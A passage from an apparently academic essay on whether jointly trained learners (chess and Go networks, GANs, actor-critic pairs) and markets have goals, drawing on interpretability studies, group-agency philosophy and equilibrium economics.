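According to Jenner and colleagues, this version of Leela learned by imitating the search results of an earlier model. A network can learn to look ahead by copying the output of a search that looks ahead, without any separate pressure to want the result.

### Winning moves that the network drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, came close to running the test that would distinguish a goal from a habit. They worked out which move the same Leela network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the last. They collected 8,648 such positions, and in 45.6 percent of them the winning line ends in checkmate.

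The network's look-ahead still worked in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on them and got similar patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. But the kind of move the network favoured changed across its layers. The early and middle layers preferred threats against the opponent, and the late layers increasingly preferred safety. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the positions, and in 68.3 percent the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles whose solutions it had dropped.

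In 97.0 percent of these positions, the network predicted a better result after the winning move than after the familiar kind of move it chose. For these positions, that supports the view that the network, on its own, acts from habit.

However, the network can make that prediction only by examining the board after each move in a separate pass, so the prediction wasn't available when it chose its move. Sandmann and colleagues also picked these positions because the network fails on them, whereas it solved 88.6 percent of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. With enough search, the full program also finds the dropped moves, which fits the view that most of the aiming at a win happens in the search.

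The same study bears on premise 2. The network's loss rewards agreement with the search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the dropped puzzles. On average, the search put 93.1 percent of its weight on the winning move. The loss would therefore have favoured that move, but the network trained to reduce that loss plays a different one. The researchers think these positions almost certainly never came up in training, where a preference for safe moves was usually sensible. Reducing the loss on positions that do come up doesn't determine what a network will do in other positions, and a claim about its goal is partly a claim about those positions too.

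Sandmann and colleagues saw dropped moves in several Leela networks but tested the cause in only one. Their measures of safety come from an older chess program and may not match anything the network represents. They also cite studies from 2025 and 2026 that found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a one-player puzzle about pushing boxes, so a network can learn to plan without self-play.

### Measurements on language models

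It is hard to tell whether KataGo lacks a goal or lacks a skill, and researchers who study language models have the same problem. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a measure that rates a system as more goal-directed the more closely its behaviour matches that of a system pursuing a given goal. Random behaviour gets the lowest score, so a system that tries hard but has no skill gets the same score as one that isn't trying.

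*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by measuring ability first. It tests a model on the component skills of a task, works out how well a system with exactly those skills could do on the whole task, and compares the model's actual result with that. Suppose a model reads a flight price correctly 95 percent of the time when that is its only task. If it must find the cheapest of twenty flights and stops after checking five, the shortfall comes from not using a skill it has. The study tested leading models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks, and most were not fully goal-directed.

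*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether an agent's behaviour still fits the goal when its environment changes. The agent handled changes that left the task equally hard, and tasks that required it to reach an intermediate goal first. It was sensitive to the task's difficulty and to irrelevant cues that looked like goals. The paper also tests whether classifiers trained on the agent's internal activity can detect information about the goal before and after the agent reasons.

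Neither study concerns models trained by self-play, but comparing a player's skills with how fully it uses them still helps explain the game results. KataGo fails even at the component skill of judging whether its ring is safe, so this method would attribute its losses to a lack of ability. Leela finds the winning move in the dropped puzzles partway through its computation, so it has the skill they require but doesn't use it. A similar comparison on a language model before and after self-play would show whether the games make it use its existing skills more fully or only add new ones. The comparison would have to include tasks unlike the games, since even KataGo looks thoroughly goal-directed against ordinary opponents.

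### A player with only one move

Researchers have much less to test in a GAN generator. It makes each picture in one step, and its loss depends on the pictures it has just made, so it has no future moves to represent. Leela's network also works in a single pass, but it chooses moves in a game that continues, and its training favoured moves whose benefits came several turns later.

At most, a generator might form a rough picture in its early layers, estimate how real it looks, and correct it in the later ones, which would direct its output at an outcome within a single pass. But it could also produce faces with matching eyes without any such check, because training had removed the parameters that produced mismatched ones. The finished pictures would look the same either way, so researchers would have to examine the layers one at a time, as they did with Leela.

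## When a group of learners counts as one agent

The experiments on KataGo and Leela examined one network at a time, but Premise 3 is about all the players together. It is the claim that a process that reduces no single function has no goal. Testing it requires an account of what it means for a group of learners to have a goal. That account can't define a goal as a function that training reduces, because that would make the premise true by definition.

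### Groups of people

We often explain what companies, courts and states do by attributing aims to them as groups, even though their members want different things. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defended this practice in *Group Agency* (2011). List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) restates their three conditions for being an agent. An agent has something like beliefs about how things are, something like desires about how they should be, and a capacity to act on its desires in line with its beliefs. Someone who wants tea, believes there is tea in the kitchen and goes there to get it meets all three.

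Many groups are not agents. Treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent explains nothing about them. Workers on strike cooperate, but in List's view the agents are still the individual workers. A company can count as one agent even when its members disagree about what it should do, as long as we need to treat it as an agent to explain its behaviour. So conflicting losses do not by themselves prevent a group of learners from having a goal.

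A group's view can also differ from its members' views. Pauer-Studer (2016), in *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency*, describes an example that List and Pettit use, in which three judges decide a contract case. The defendant is liable only if the contract forbade an act and the defendant did it.

| | Did the contract forbid the act? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
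| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for liability and a majority rejects liability. List and Pettit cite a general theorem that no voting rule can work for every combination of consistent views, always produce a consistent result, count all members equally, and decide each question only by the votes on it, in the same way for every question.

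They think a group should usually give up the last requirement. The court could vote only on the two reasons and let the verdict follow from those votes, which would make this defendant liable. If there were three reasons and each judge rejected a different one, this procedure would find the defendant liable even though all three judges would have let the defendant off. The verdict would then belong to the court and to none of its members, and it would come from the procedure that connects them. Joint training also connects its players by a procedure, so it might have an aim that none of its players has.

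Pauer-Studer objects that a procedure is not enough for group agency. List and Pettit's conditions are loose enough for a simple robot to meet them, and she denies that a robot literally has beliefs and desires. In her view, a group agent must also understand itself as committed to certain norms and values. Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency, including the acquiescence of the members and a capacity for commitment. It would be implausible to attribute these to a pair of image networks. But a standard that high would not support the argument about self-play, because the players would not have goals by that standard either. Accepting premise 2 already requires a thinner sense of "goal".

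### Two models of the same group

Jørgensen and colleagues use such a thin sense of agency, in which correct prediction is enough to make a group an agent. List would call correct prediction good evidence of agency, but for him being an agent means meeting the three conditions.

Their account compares a detailed model of the group with a simpler one. The detailed model contains every player's action, everything the actions affect, and the rule that determines each of these. A player's policy is the rule that determines its action. An experimenter can replace any rule, for example by changing which outcomes bring a reward, and the players then adopt policies that fit the new situation and one another. Unless stated otherwise, a policy fits when it has the lowest expected loss given the other rules, so the model describes players at equilibrium.

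In the simpler model, a single agent with a single loss takes the place of the group. Three things connect the two models:

- a list of which detailed variables each simple variable stands for;
- a translation of their values, so that two players' actions might become one joint action;
- a translation of the experimenter's changes, so that a change to the detailed model becomes a change to the simple one.

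A group of learners counts as a collective agent if a simple model that treats the group as a single agent is valid, meaning that it gives the same possible outcomes as the detailed model of the individual players. The outcomes must match when nobody changes anything and after every change to the detailed model that can be translated into the simple one. To test a change, one makes it in the detailed model, lets the players adjust and translates the result, then compares that with what the single agent does after adjusting to the translated change.

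The test's result depends heavily on the translations. The test leaves out changes that have no translation, and Jørgensen and colleagues put almost no restrictions on how the other changes translate, because they think this should depend on the context. A model with a constant loss also fits any group, just as it fits any generator. They point out that it avoids false predictions only because it makes no real predictions.

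### An actor and a critic

An actor-critic method, a common kind of reinforcement learning, has two players. The critic estimates the reward that each action will bring, and the actor chooses an action. In the one-step version that Kenton and colleagues also studied, the action affects the state of the world, and the state determines the reward r. If q(a) is the critic's estimate for action a, then

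loss of the actor = −q(a) and loss of the critic = (r − q(a))².

The actor's loss is low when the critic's estimate is high, even if the actual reward is low. The critic's loss is low when its estimate is accurate, whether the reward is high or low. So neither player's loss is the negative of the reward.

Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 leads to it with probability 0.9. State 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and state 0 gives the same reward with probability 0.1. Action 0 then earns 0.24 on average and action 1 earns 0.73. An accurate critic estimates these values, so the actor chooses action 1. The simpler model has no critic, and its single agent chooses whichever action earns more. The table compares the two models after several changes.

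| Change | Average reward of action 0 | Average reward of action 1 | Actor and critic choose | Single reward-seeker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| The actions swap their effects on the state | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| The states swap their chances of a reward | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| The experimenter fixes the critic's estimates at 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0 | 1 |

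Kenton and colleagues suggested that a single-agent model describes this system correctly, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove it for every setting of the probabilities. Their proof covers the kinds of change in the second and third rows of the table but not the last row, because the simpler model has no critic to change. The pair therefore acts as a single reward-seeker only while the critic keeps learning accurate estimates.

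Looking at the players separately can be misleading in practice. If the critic's estimates stay fixed, the actor doesn't respond to a change in how actions affect the world. Kenton and colleagues describe a problem, which Paul Christiano had raised with them, in which a plausible but mistaken diagram shows only the critic as an agent. That diagram implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, although the system does influence both.

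The proof also relies on the critic estimating both actions correctly. The critic's loss depends only on its estimate for the action the actor takes, so a wrong estimate for the other action doesn't increase the loss. If the estimates are 0.24 for action 0 and 0 for action 1, the actor stays with action 0 and neither player can lower its loss by changing alone. This is an equilibrium, but the pair gets 0.24 when it could get 0.73. In training, the actor has to keep trying both actions for the critic to correct its estimate.

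### What the actor and critic imply for premise 3

The actor and critic have no potential. Let p be the probability that the actor takes action 1, q₀ and q₁ the critic's estimates for the two actions, and m₁ the true average reward of action 1. Then

push on p = q₁ − q₀, whose derivative with respect to q₁ is 1;

push on q₁ = 2p(m₁ − q₁), whose derivative with respect to p is 2(m₁ − q₁).

A potential exists only if these derivatives are equal everywhere. When the critic's estimate is correct, the second is 0 and the first is not, so no positive weights for the two players can make them equal. The pair still acts as one agent that seeks reward. So if "reduces no single function" means having no potential, premise 3 is false.

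A defender could fall back on the more useful reading of premise 1, which concerns whether training reliably lowers some function stated beforehand. Once the critic is accurate, the push on p is the difference between the two actions' true rewards, so each small step raises the average reward. The actor and critic then lower a function that someone could have stated beforehand, minus the average reward. While the critic is still wrong, they may raise that function. With estimates of 0.5 and 0.2 in the example above, the actor at first moves toward the worse action.

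I think the example doesn't refute this version of premise 3. But the argument works only if "reduces no single function" means the same thing in premises 1 and 3. If it means that there is no potential, premise 1 is easy to establish but premise 3 is false. On the other reading, premise 3 is more plausible, but nobody has shown that most GANs satisfy premise 1.

### The same test on a GAN

The simplest GAN with ideal players has much the same structure as the actor-critic case, with the generator as the actor and the discriminator as the critic. Jørgensen and colleagues don't discuss GANs themselves. The simpler model leaves out the discriminator and has one agent, which chooses the whole distribution of generated samples. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between that distribution and the real data.

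Suppose the data for the coin in the discussion of premise 1 changed so that heads came up 70 percent of the time instead of 50. At the new equilibrium of the two-player game, the generator produces heads 70 percent of the time, because the discriminator could detect any other share. The single agent also chooses 70 percent, because the divergence is zero only there. The two models agree for any other change to the data too, so by this test the generator and discriminator together have the goal of matching the data.

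The players' losses are exactly opposed in this game, and their joint process has no potential when both networks take small steps at once. But the pair, treated as a single agent, has a loss that depends only on the generated samples and the real ones. The self-play argument's conclusion that the players have goals and the process has none is therefore false in this case. This loss also makes the pair's goal easier to state than either player's.

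As with the actor and critic, the match no longer holds if the discriminator stops learning. The derivation also assumes an equilibrium, and the GANs that Berard and colleagues examined had not reached one. For a real GAN, the match could only be approximate. Researchers could measure how close the match is by changing the training data, continuing to train both networks, and comparing the new images with the new data.

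### One loss shared by two players

If players can have a common goal without a common loss, one might at least expect a common loss to guarantee a common goal. Jørgensen and colleagues show that it doesn't. In their example, each of two players chooses 0 or 1, and both receive the same loss:

| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Player 1 chooses 1 | 0 | −2 |

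If both players choose 1, neither can do better by switching alone. The same is true if both choose 0, because switching alone would raise the loss from −1 to 0. Both pairs are therefore equilibria. A single agent choosing for both players would always choose 1 for each, giving a loss of −2. The detailed model allows two outcomes and the simpler model allows only one, so the models don't match and the players are not a collective agent.

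This game has a potential, which is the shared loss. Let x and y be the probabilities that the players choose 1. The push on x is 3y − 1 and the push on y is 3x − 1, so x + y falls when it is below 2/3 and rises when it is above. With small steps, players who start with x + y below 2/3 end up both choosing 0. If the starting probabilities are random and evenly spread between 0 and 1, this happens in two cases out of nine.

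One network that controlled both probabilities would follow the same path and get stuck just as often. The test compares the group with an agent that always finds the best option, and many single learners would fail it too. Anyone who says that a single network stuck in a local minimum still has its loss as a goal should say the same of these two players.

The result also depends on how the players reason. Jørgensen and colleagues consider players who each assume the other will adapt. Such a player expects a loss of −1 from choosing 0 and −2 from choosing 1, so it chooses 1. Both players then choose 1, the two models agree, and the pair counts as one agent. Ordinary training updates instead treat the other player as fixed.

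### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, each of two players shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ, so one player's loss is always the other's gain. The following derivation applies Jørgensen and colleagues' definitions to this game, which they don't discuss.

At the only equilibrium, both players show heads half the time, and each of the four combinations comes up a quarter of the time. Suppose a single agent chose both coins. An agent that minimises its expected loss never chooses a combination with a higher loss than another, so it could show all four only if they all had the same loss. The only loss function that fits the pair's play is therefore constant.

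The problem is clearer when the stakes change. Suppose a match on heads now wins player 1 three points instead of one, and costs player 2 three. At the new equilibrium, each player shows heads a third of the time, so two heads come up one time in nine, two tails four times in nine, and each mixed pair two times in nine. A single agent choosing these combinations would still need a constant loss, because all four still occur, but a constant loss would not explain why it moved from the old frequencies to the new ones.

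Partly to exclude empty cases, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two situations. The pair in matching pennies qualifies because its frequencies of play change with the stakes, even though the constant loss doesn't explain the change. A stricter definition would also require the loss to explain the difference.

The result changes if the players choose probabilities instead of coins. The pair's joint choice is then a single point, one half for each player, and a loss can have its minimum there. An obvious candidate is the total amount the players could gain by switching to their best replies, which Nie and colleagues trained their language model to reduce. A single agent with this loss would choose the equilibrium whatever the stakes.

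This fit is less impressive than the one for the GAN. The detailed model already assumes that the players are at equilibrium, and a loss that measures the distance from equilibrium repeats that assumption. Computing it also requires both players' losses, so the description is no simpler. With the GAN, someone who knows only the real data can predict what the pair will produce, without knowing that there is a discriminator. I think the better standard for a collective goal is that it predicts the group's behaviour more simply than the members' separate goals do.

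### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues tried their test in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each citizen benefits from the pollution that their own country produces, up to a point, and suffers from the world's total. As a loss, this is

−a·q + b·q² + d·Q²,

where q is the country's pollution, Q is the world's, and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. Each country chooses its pollution by vote. An intervention such as a tax lowers a for some citizens, and the countries settle into a new equilibrium. The simpler model replaces the citizens of each country with a single agent, whose loss has the same form.

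They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, payments make it best for citizens to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the lowest total loss for its citizens. Under median voting, the country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels. Under the random dictator rule, it follows the preferences of one citizen picked at random.

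Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 simulated interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. They then tested the predicted pollution on 500 other interventions. For comparison, they also predicted that pollution would not change after each intervention. The errors below are averages, summed over the five countries.

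| Voting rule | Error when countries are agents | Error when assuming no change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The result for the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule is mainly a check on the method, because we can prove that each country is exactly one agent by adding up the citizens' losses, which gives a loss of the same form. There is no such proof for median voting, so the small error there is more interesting. One fixed loss fits badly under a random dictator, as expected, because the country's preferences are different each time.

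The simulation is weak evidence that the countries under median voting are agents. The network supplies one adjustable number per country, and for any five levels of pollution there are five numbers that make those levels the equilibrium, so the simpler model could reproduce any outcome if the network learned the right numbers. The model's low error under median voting shows that pollution there depends on citizens' preferences in a way that a network can learn. Its high error under the random dictator may only show that nobody can predict a random draw.

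The network also receives the changes for all 1,000 citizens when it sets each country's number. A harder test would let each country's number depend only on its own citizens, so the country's reaction to events in other countries would have to follow from its supposed goal. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity ahead of realism.

### Ruling out a collective agent

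Jørgensen and colleagues' account can also show that a group is not an agent. They prove that if no member changes its policy when the rules of the situation change, the group cannot be a non-trivial agent in any simpler model that meets two conditions. Every possible change to the simpler model must correspond to some change in the detailed one, and the simpler model must distinguish any situations that the members can tell apart.

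The condition on situations prevents us from mistaking a change in a program's inputs for a change in its policy. Suppose a frozen program always goes left when it sees red and right when it sees green. If a simpler model records only that the program saw a light, and green lights become more common, the program will go right more often and appear to have changed its policy.

This result implies that connecting a frozen generator to a frozen discriminator doesn't create an agent, which agrees with Kenton and colleagues' conclusion that a frozen policy is generally not an agent. The result depends on whether the members adapt and doesn't involve potentials. All the members adapt in joint training, so the result can't show that a joint training process has no goal.

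### Groups that never settle

Premise 3 looks strongest for processes that cycle, and the account has little to offer there. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models describe equilibria and miss the cycles that can arise when several players learn. They allow for looser standards of rationality, under which players may, for example, only come close to their best reply or follow gradient updates. That would help with a GAN that ends up near an equilibrium, but not with one that keeps cycling.

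Matching pennies is itself a circling game. If x and y are the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads, player 1's average loss is −(2x − 1)(2y − 1) and player 2's is the same with the sign reversed. If the training steps are small and the circle stays within the range of possible probabilities, each of the four combinations of heads and tails still comes up a quarter of the time on average over a full lap. The derivation above therefore also describes the players' average behaviour during training, though not their behaviour at any one moment.

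A training process that circles a point can still respond to a change in the game. If the two losses are xy and −xy, replacing x with x − a and y with y − b in both makes training circle (a, b) instead of (0, 0). Its average position over each lap is then (a, b), but it never gets closer to that point. A process that circles an outcome for ever is not directed at it in any ordinary sense, so it seems right to say that this process has no goal.

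The missing potential is not the reason, however. The penalised version of this game has no potential either, but with small enough steps its training settles at (a, b), wherever the experimenter puts that point. A single agent minimising the sum of the two losses would end up there too.

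## How far the comparison with markets holds

Each trader in a market tries to make a profit, while the market as a whole doesn't seem to try for anything. If a group of people with goals can lack a goal of its own, perhaps a group of learners can too. Economists have studied whether a group has a goal of its own for longer than machine-learning researchers have, and their answer depends on the market.

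### Learners that trade with one another

In their work on smooth markets, Balduzzi and colleagues turn the comparison into a definition. They call the players firms, and a firm's loss is the negative of its profit. A game is a smooth market if every firm's loss has the form

ℓᵢ(w) = aᵢ(wᵢ) + Σⱼ hᵢⱼ(wᵢ, wⱼ), with hᵢⱼ + hⱼᵢ = 0,

where the sum runs over all the other firms. The term aᵢ depends only on the firm's own parameters. The term hᵢⱼ is what firm i pays firm j, and it is negative when the money flows the other way. So each exchange between two firms sums to zero, and firms affect one another only through these payments.

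The simplest GAN is a smooth market with two firms, and self-play among a population of separate networks is a smooth market with many. In each pair, the stronger network gains an amount equal to its chance of winning minus one half, and the weaker one loses the same amount. Balduzzi and colleagues also count adversarial training as a smooth market. In it, a classifier faces one opponent for each item of data, and each opponent alters its item to make the classifier fail.

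The firms do not necessarily maximise their total profit. When we add up all the losses, the payments between firms cancel and only the terms aᵢ remain. The firms would maximise total profit only if each ignored its dealings with the others, and total revenue only if each ignored its costs.

For example, suppose that firm 1 orders x units from firm 2 at a price y, and the losses are

ℓ₁ = xy + ½(x − 1)² and ℓ₂ = −xy + ½(y − 1)².

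Firm 1 needs one unit, and firm 2 incurs a loss if it sets a price far from 1. The firms' total loss is lowest, at zero, when firm 1 buys x = 1 unit at a price of y = 1. But firm 1 then pays 1 for the unit, when going without it would mean a loss of only ½. If both firms follow their gradients in small steps, they settle at x = 0 and y = 1, where firm 1 buys nothing and the total loss is ½.

Ruling out total profit and total revenue leaves other functions possible, so Balduzzi and colleagues use the symmetry test described under premise 1. Since hᵢⱼ and hⱼᵢ are opposites, so are the cross derivatives between two firms, and the test fails wherever these derivatives aren't zero. A few smooth markets pass, such as the game with the losses x² + y² and −(x² + y²). In the others, no potential exists, and Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that a collective of profit-maximising agents is not rational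 because its members don't optimise a shared objective.

As in the discussion of premise 2, being rational here means acting on a forecast of improvement. The firms' forecasts don't add up to a forecast for the whole. In the paper's example, firm 1's loss is −xy and firm 2's is xy. At x = y = 1, firm 1 plans to raise x to 2 and expects its loss to drop from −1 to −2. Firm 2 plans to lower y to 0 and expects its loss to drop from 1 to 0. Together they expect a gain of 2. When both move, both losses are zero, so firm 1 is worse off by 1 and firm 2 is better off by 1. The total can't change, because the two losses always sum to zero.

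### Legibility

Balduzzi and colleagues therefore add up the firms' forecasts instead. For a firm that follows its gradient, they define the forecast as half the squared length of that gradient, which measures how much the firm expects to gain by moving. Each firm can also predict how its forecast will change as it moves, assuming the others stay still. A collective is legible if the sum of these predictions correctly shows whether the total forecast is about to rise or fall.

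For example, in a game where one player sets x and has the loss xy + 0.05x², and the other sets y and has the loss −xy + 0.05y², the push on x at x = y = 1 is −1.1 and the push on y is 0.9. The changes in the table are rates per unit of training time.

| | Forecast | Change the firm predicts | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 0.605 | −0.121 | +0.869 |
| Firm 2 | 0.405 | −0.081 | −1.071 |
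| Total | 1.010 | −0.202 | −0.202 |

Each firm's forecast for itself is badly wrong because it ignores the other firm's movement. But including that movement would add 0.99 to firm 1's forecast and subtract 0.99 from firm 2's, so the sum of the two forecasts is right. The general proof for smooth markets uses the same cancellation.

The game with a potential from the discussion of premise 1, whose losses are −xy + 0.05x² and −xy + 0.05y², is not legible. At x = y = 1 each firm predicts that its forecast will fall at the rate 0.081, but the total of the two forecasts rises at the rate 1.458 because the firms push each other further from zero. So the firms can't tell where this game is heading, even though their joint training reduces a single function.

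If every firm's loss curves upward in its own parameters, as these do, each firm always predicts that its forecast will fall. Because of legibility, the total forecast then falls throughout training until no firm expects to gain by moving. Anyone who knows the losses can write down this total beforehand. On the intermediate reading of premise 1, which concerns whether training reliably lowers some function stated in advance, such a smooth market therefore has an objective, even though it has no potential.

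Neural networks rarely have losses that curve upward everywhere, so the result holds for them at best near a stable equilibrium. Elsewhere the total forecast may rise. In one of the paper's examples, the parameters move away from an unstable equilibrium toward a closed loop around it, which they then follow forever. All these results also assume infinitely small steps.

### Drexler's claim

Balduzzi and colleagues cite the engineer K. Eric Drexler for the view that the collective isn't rational. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues that a large set of capable AI systems would not necessarily behave like one agent with one goal. He points out that there is no standard way to combine the preferences of several agents into one. Game theory also shows that rational agents may fail to reach a Pareto-optimal state, in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.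 Drexler adds that conflict among the systems can be useful to the person they serve, and gives GANs as an example.

Like markets, jointly trained systems need not maximise a single function, but the comparison gives much less support to the claim that they maximise none. Even without a standard way to combine the members' preferences, some other function may fit the group's behaviour. In the ideal GAN, for example, the two losses always sum to zero, yet the pair behaves like a single agent that matches the data.

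The point about Pareto optimality doesn't apply to that GAN, because one player's loss is always the other's gain. Neither can improve without hurting the other, so every state is Pareto optimal. In games where the players share some interests, the outcome can depend on how they reason, as it did for the two players with a shared loss in the previous section.

Drexler considers another objection more fundamental. Someone dealing with several agents can consult one or go to its competitor, and a model that treats them as one agent leaves out this choice. But a customer can also talk to a company's sales staff and then to its lawyers, and we still explain much of what the company does by attributing aims to it. A single-agent model leaves out many facts about a group, but what matters is whether it predicts the behaviour we care about.

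Drexler also argues that designers can avoid collusion by using fixed functions, which cannot negotiate or adapt to another agent's purpose. That fits the result that a group of frozen policies isn't an agent, but players in joint training keep adapting. He concedes that combinations of AI services could act as a unified agent, and he calls the unintended emergence of problematic agent behaviour a real concern.

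### A market order without ends

In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), the English text of a 1968 lecture, the economist Friedrich Hayek gives the classic statement that markets have no goal. He says that in an economy in the strict sense, someone consciously uses means to serve a single ranking of ends. A market order instead serves the separate and often conflicting ends of everyone who takes part, and Hayek writes that it "cannot legitimately be said to have definite objectives".

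He then argues that a market can't maximize the total value of its output, because there is no common ranking for comparing one person's wants with another's. He grants that competition tends to leave each product to those who can make it most cheaply. Whatever mix of goods people end up with, they get about as much of it as known methods allow. Chance partly determines which mix that is and who gets what.

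Hayek denies that anyone's ranking of ends governs the result. That leaves open whether some mathematical function falls as prices adjust, which is the question in premise 1. His standard also can't support both halves of the argument about self-play, because a GAN generator doesn't consciously rank ends as traders do, and so has no goal by that standard either.

### A quantity that no trader cares about

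In his 1952 article *Spatial Price Equilibrium and Linear Programming*, the economist Paul Samuelson found a function of this kind for trade between regions. He showed that competitive trade maximises this function, although no trader knows or cares about it.

Suppose that grain costs 2 in town A and 10 in town B. Each unit shipped from A to B raises the price in A by 1 and lowers the price in B by 1, and shipping costs 2 per unit. After q units, a trader who ships one more earns about

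(10 − q) − (2 + q) − 2 = 6 − 2q.

Traders ship more as long as the next unit is profitable, so shipments settle at q = 3, with prices of 5 and 7. If shipments grow at a rate proportional to the profit on the next unit, they follow gradient descent on q² − 6q, which is lowest at q = 3.

This function isn't the traders' total loss. Their total profit is q(6 − 2q), which is highest at q = 1.5 and falls to zero at q = 3. By competing, the traders eliminate the profit each of them seeks. Trade instead maximises 6q − q², the combined benefit to the sellers in A, the buyers in B and the traders, which reaches 9 at q = 3.

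A textbook chapter, *Economic Equilibria*, finds equilibrium prices by pretending that a single broker handles every transaction. In the grain example, the broker would buy each unit for the least its seller would accept, sell it for the most its buyer would pay, and earn 6q − q² after shipping costs. If the starting price in B rises from 10 to 14, the broker and the competing traders would both ship 5 units. The traders therefore act as one agent with the broker's loss, by the formal test for collective agents.

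That does not settle whether the market has a purpose. Samuelson's Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), compares such functions to those in physics. The path of a falling apple minimises a certain integral over time, and physicists find this description useful, but nobody thinks the apple chooses its path. Samuelson thinks such functions are worth using for the predictions they allow, and he complains that people who argue about whether companies maximise profit rarely ask what observable difference it would make.

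In his example of such a difference, a profit-maximising firm that buys more caviar whenever fertiliser becomes more expensive must also buy more fertiliser whenever caviar becomes more expensive, even if nobody has observed this. The prediction is the symmetry test in another form, and it fails for buyers who aren't maximising one function.

According to Samuelson, some economic systems can't usefully be related to a maximum. His example is a model of booms and slumps in which spending raises income and rising income raises investment. Such a model of Europe's economy may be stable with the coefficients of 1950 and with those of 1970 but unstable with the average of the two.

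Averaging two stable training processes can produce an unstable one. Suppose one process changes x at the rate 10y − x and y at the rate −y, while another changes x at the rate −x and y at the rate 10x − y. Each process alone brings both parameters to zero. Their average changes x at the rate 5y − x and y at the rate 5x − y, so both parameters grow without limit if they start at 1. If two stable linear processes both have potentials, their average is also stable.

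### Prices that never settle

Herbert Scarf's *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (1960) gives a clear example of a market whose prices can cycle forever without reaching equilibrium. It has three consumers and three goods. Each consumer owns one unit of one good and wants that good and one other in equal amounts, as one wants left and right shoes. Consumer 1 owns good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2, consumer 2 owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and consumer 3 owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. The price of each good changes at a rate equal to the demand for it minus the supply.

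Suppose the prices are 2, 1 and 1. Consumer 1 sells the unit of good 1 for 2 and buys two thirds of a unit each of goods 1 and 2. Consumer 2 buys half a unit each of goods 2 and 3, and consumer 3 buys a third of a unit each of goods 3 and 1. Demand for good 1 is one unit, so its price doesn't change for the moment. Demand for good 2 is 7/6, so its price rises, and demand for good 3 is 5/6, so its price falls.

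Scarf proves that the sum of the squared prices and the product of the prices never change under this rule. Here the sum is 6 and the product is 2. The market is in equilibrium only when all three prices are equal. With squares that sum to 6, each price would then be about 1.41 and the product would be about 2.83, not 2. So the prices can't reach equilibrium, and they circle it forever. Since they keep returning to earlier values, no function of the prices can fall throughout.

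The comparison with the circling game is exact here. When both goods have the same price p, the effect of good 2's price on the demand for good 1 is −1/(4p), and the effect of good 1's price on the demand for good 2 is 1/(4p). Each consumer seeks the best bundle of goods, but the market's movement is not directed at any outcome.

Scarf offers three interpretations of this result. Real markets may be unstable in this way, the rule for adjusting prices may be wrong, or people may not have tastes and possessions like these. He lists several cases in which prices are known to settle, including markets with only two goods and markets in which a rise in one price increases the demand for every other good. He also gives less extreme examples in which prices still fail to settle, and he thinks instability is fairly common.

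Laboratory markets give some support to Scarf's model. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports experiments with a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both make offers and trade as they go. When the model predicted that prices would circle, average prices circled in the predicted direction, and when it predicted convergence, they converged. This is good evidence that the cycles don't depend on an imaginary auctioneer who adjusts prices before anyone trades. We can infer little from these experiments about how often ordinary markets have the structure that produces the cycles.

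Stability also depends on the rule for adjusting prices, just as it depends on the training schedule in a GAN. *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example* (Kumar and Shubik, 2004) shows that the same equilibrium can be unstable under one rule and stable under another.

### The same tastes with an objective

A small change to Scarf's market gives it a potential. Keep the three consumers' tastes, but let outsiders own the goods and give each consumer one unit of money to spend. Consumer 1 now buys 1/(p₁ + p₂) of each of goods 1 and 2, and the others do likewise. With one unit of each good for sale, the same rule for adjusting prices is gradient descent on

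p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − log(p₁ + p₂) − log(p₂ + p₃) − log(p₃ + p₁).

This function has a single minimum, where all three prices are 1. If the prices start at 2, 1 and 1, they all fall at first and end up at that minimum.

The difference comes from the consumers' incomes. In Scarf's version, a rise in the price of good 1 makes its owner richer, so the owner buys more of good 2, while a rise in the price of good 2 makes the same person buy less of good 1. If the consumer instead has a fixed sum of money, either rise reduces purchases of both goods by the same amount, and the market passes the symmetry test. Cheung, Cole and Devanur (2013) studied the class of markets in which price adjustment is gradient descent on a single convex function, and showed that it includes several well-known models with fixed budgets.

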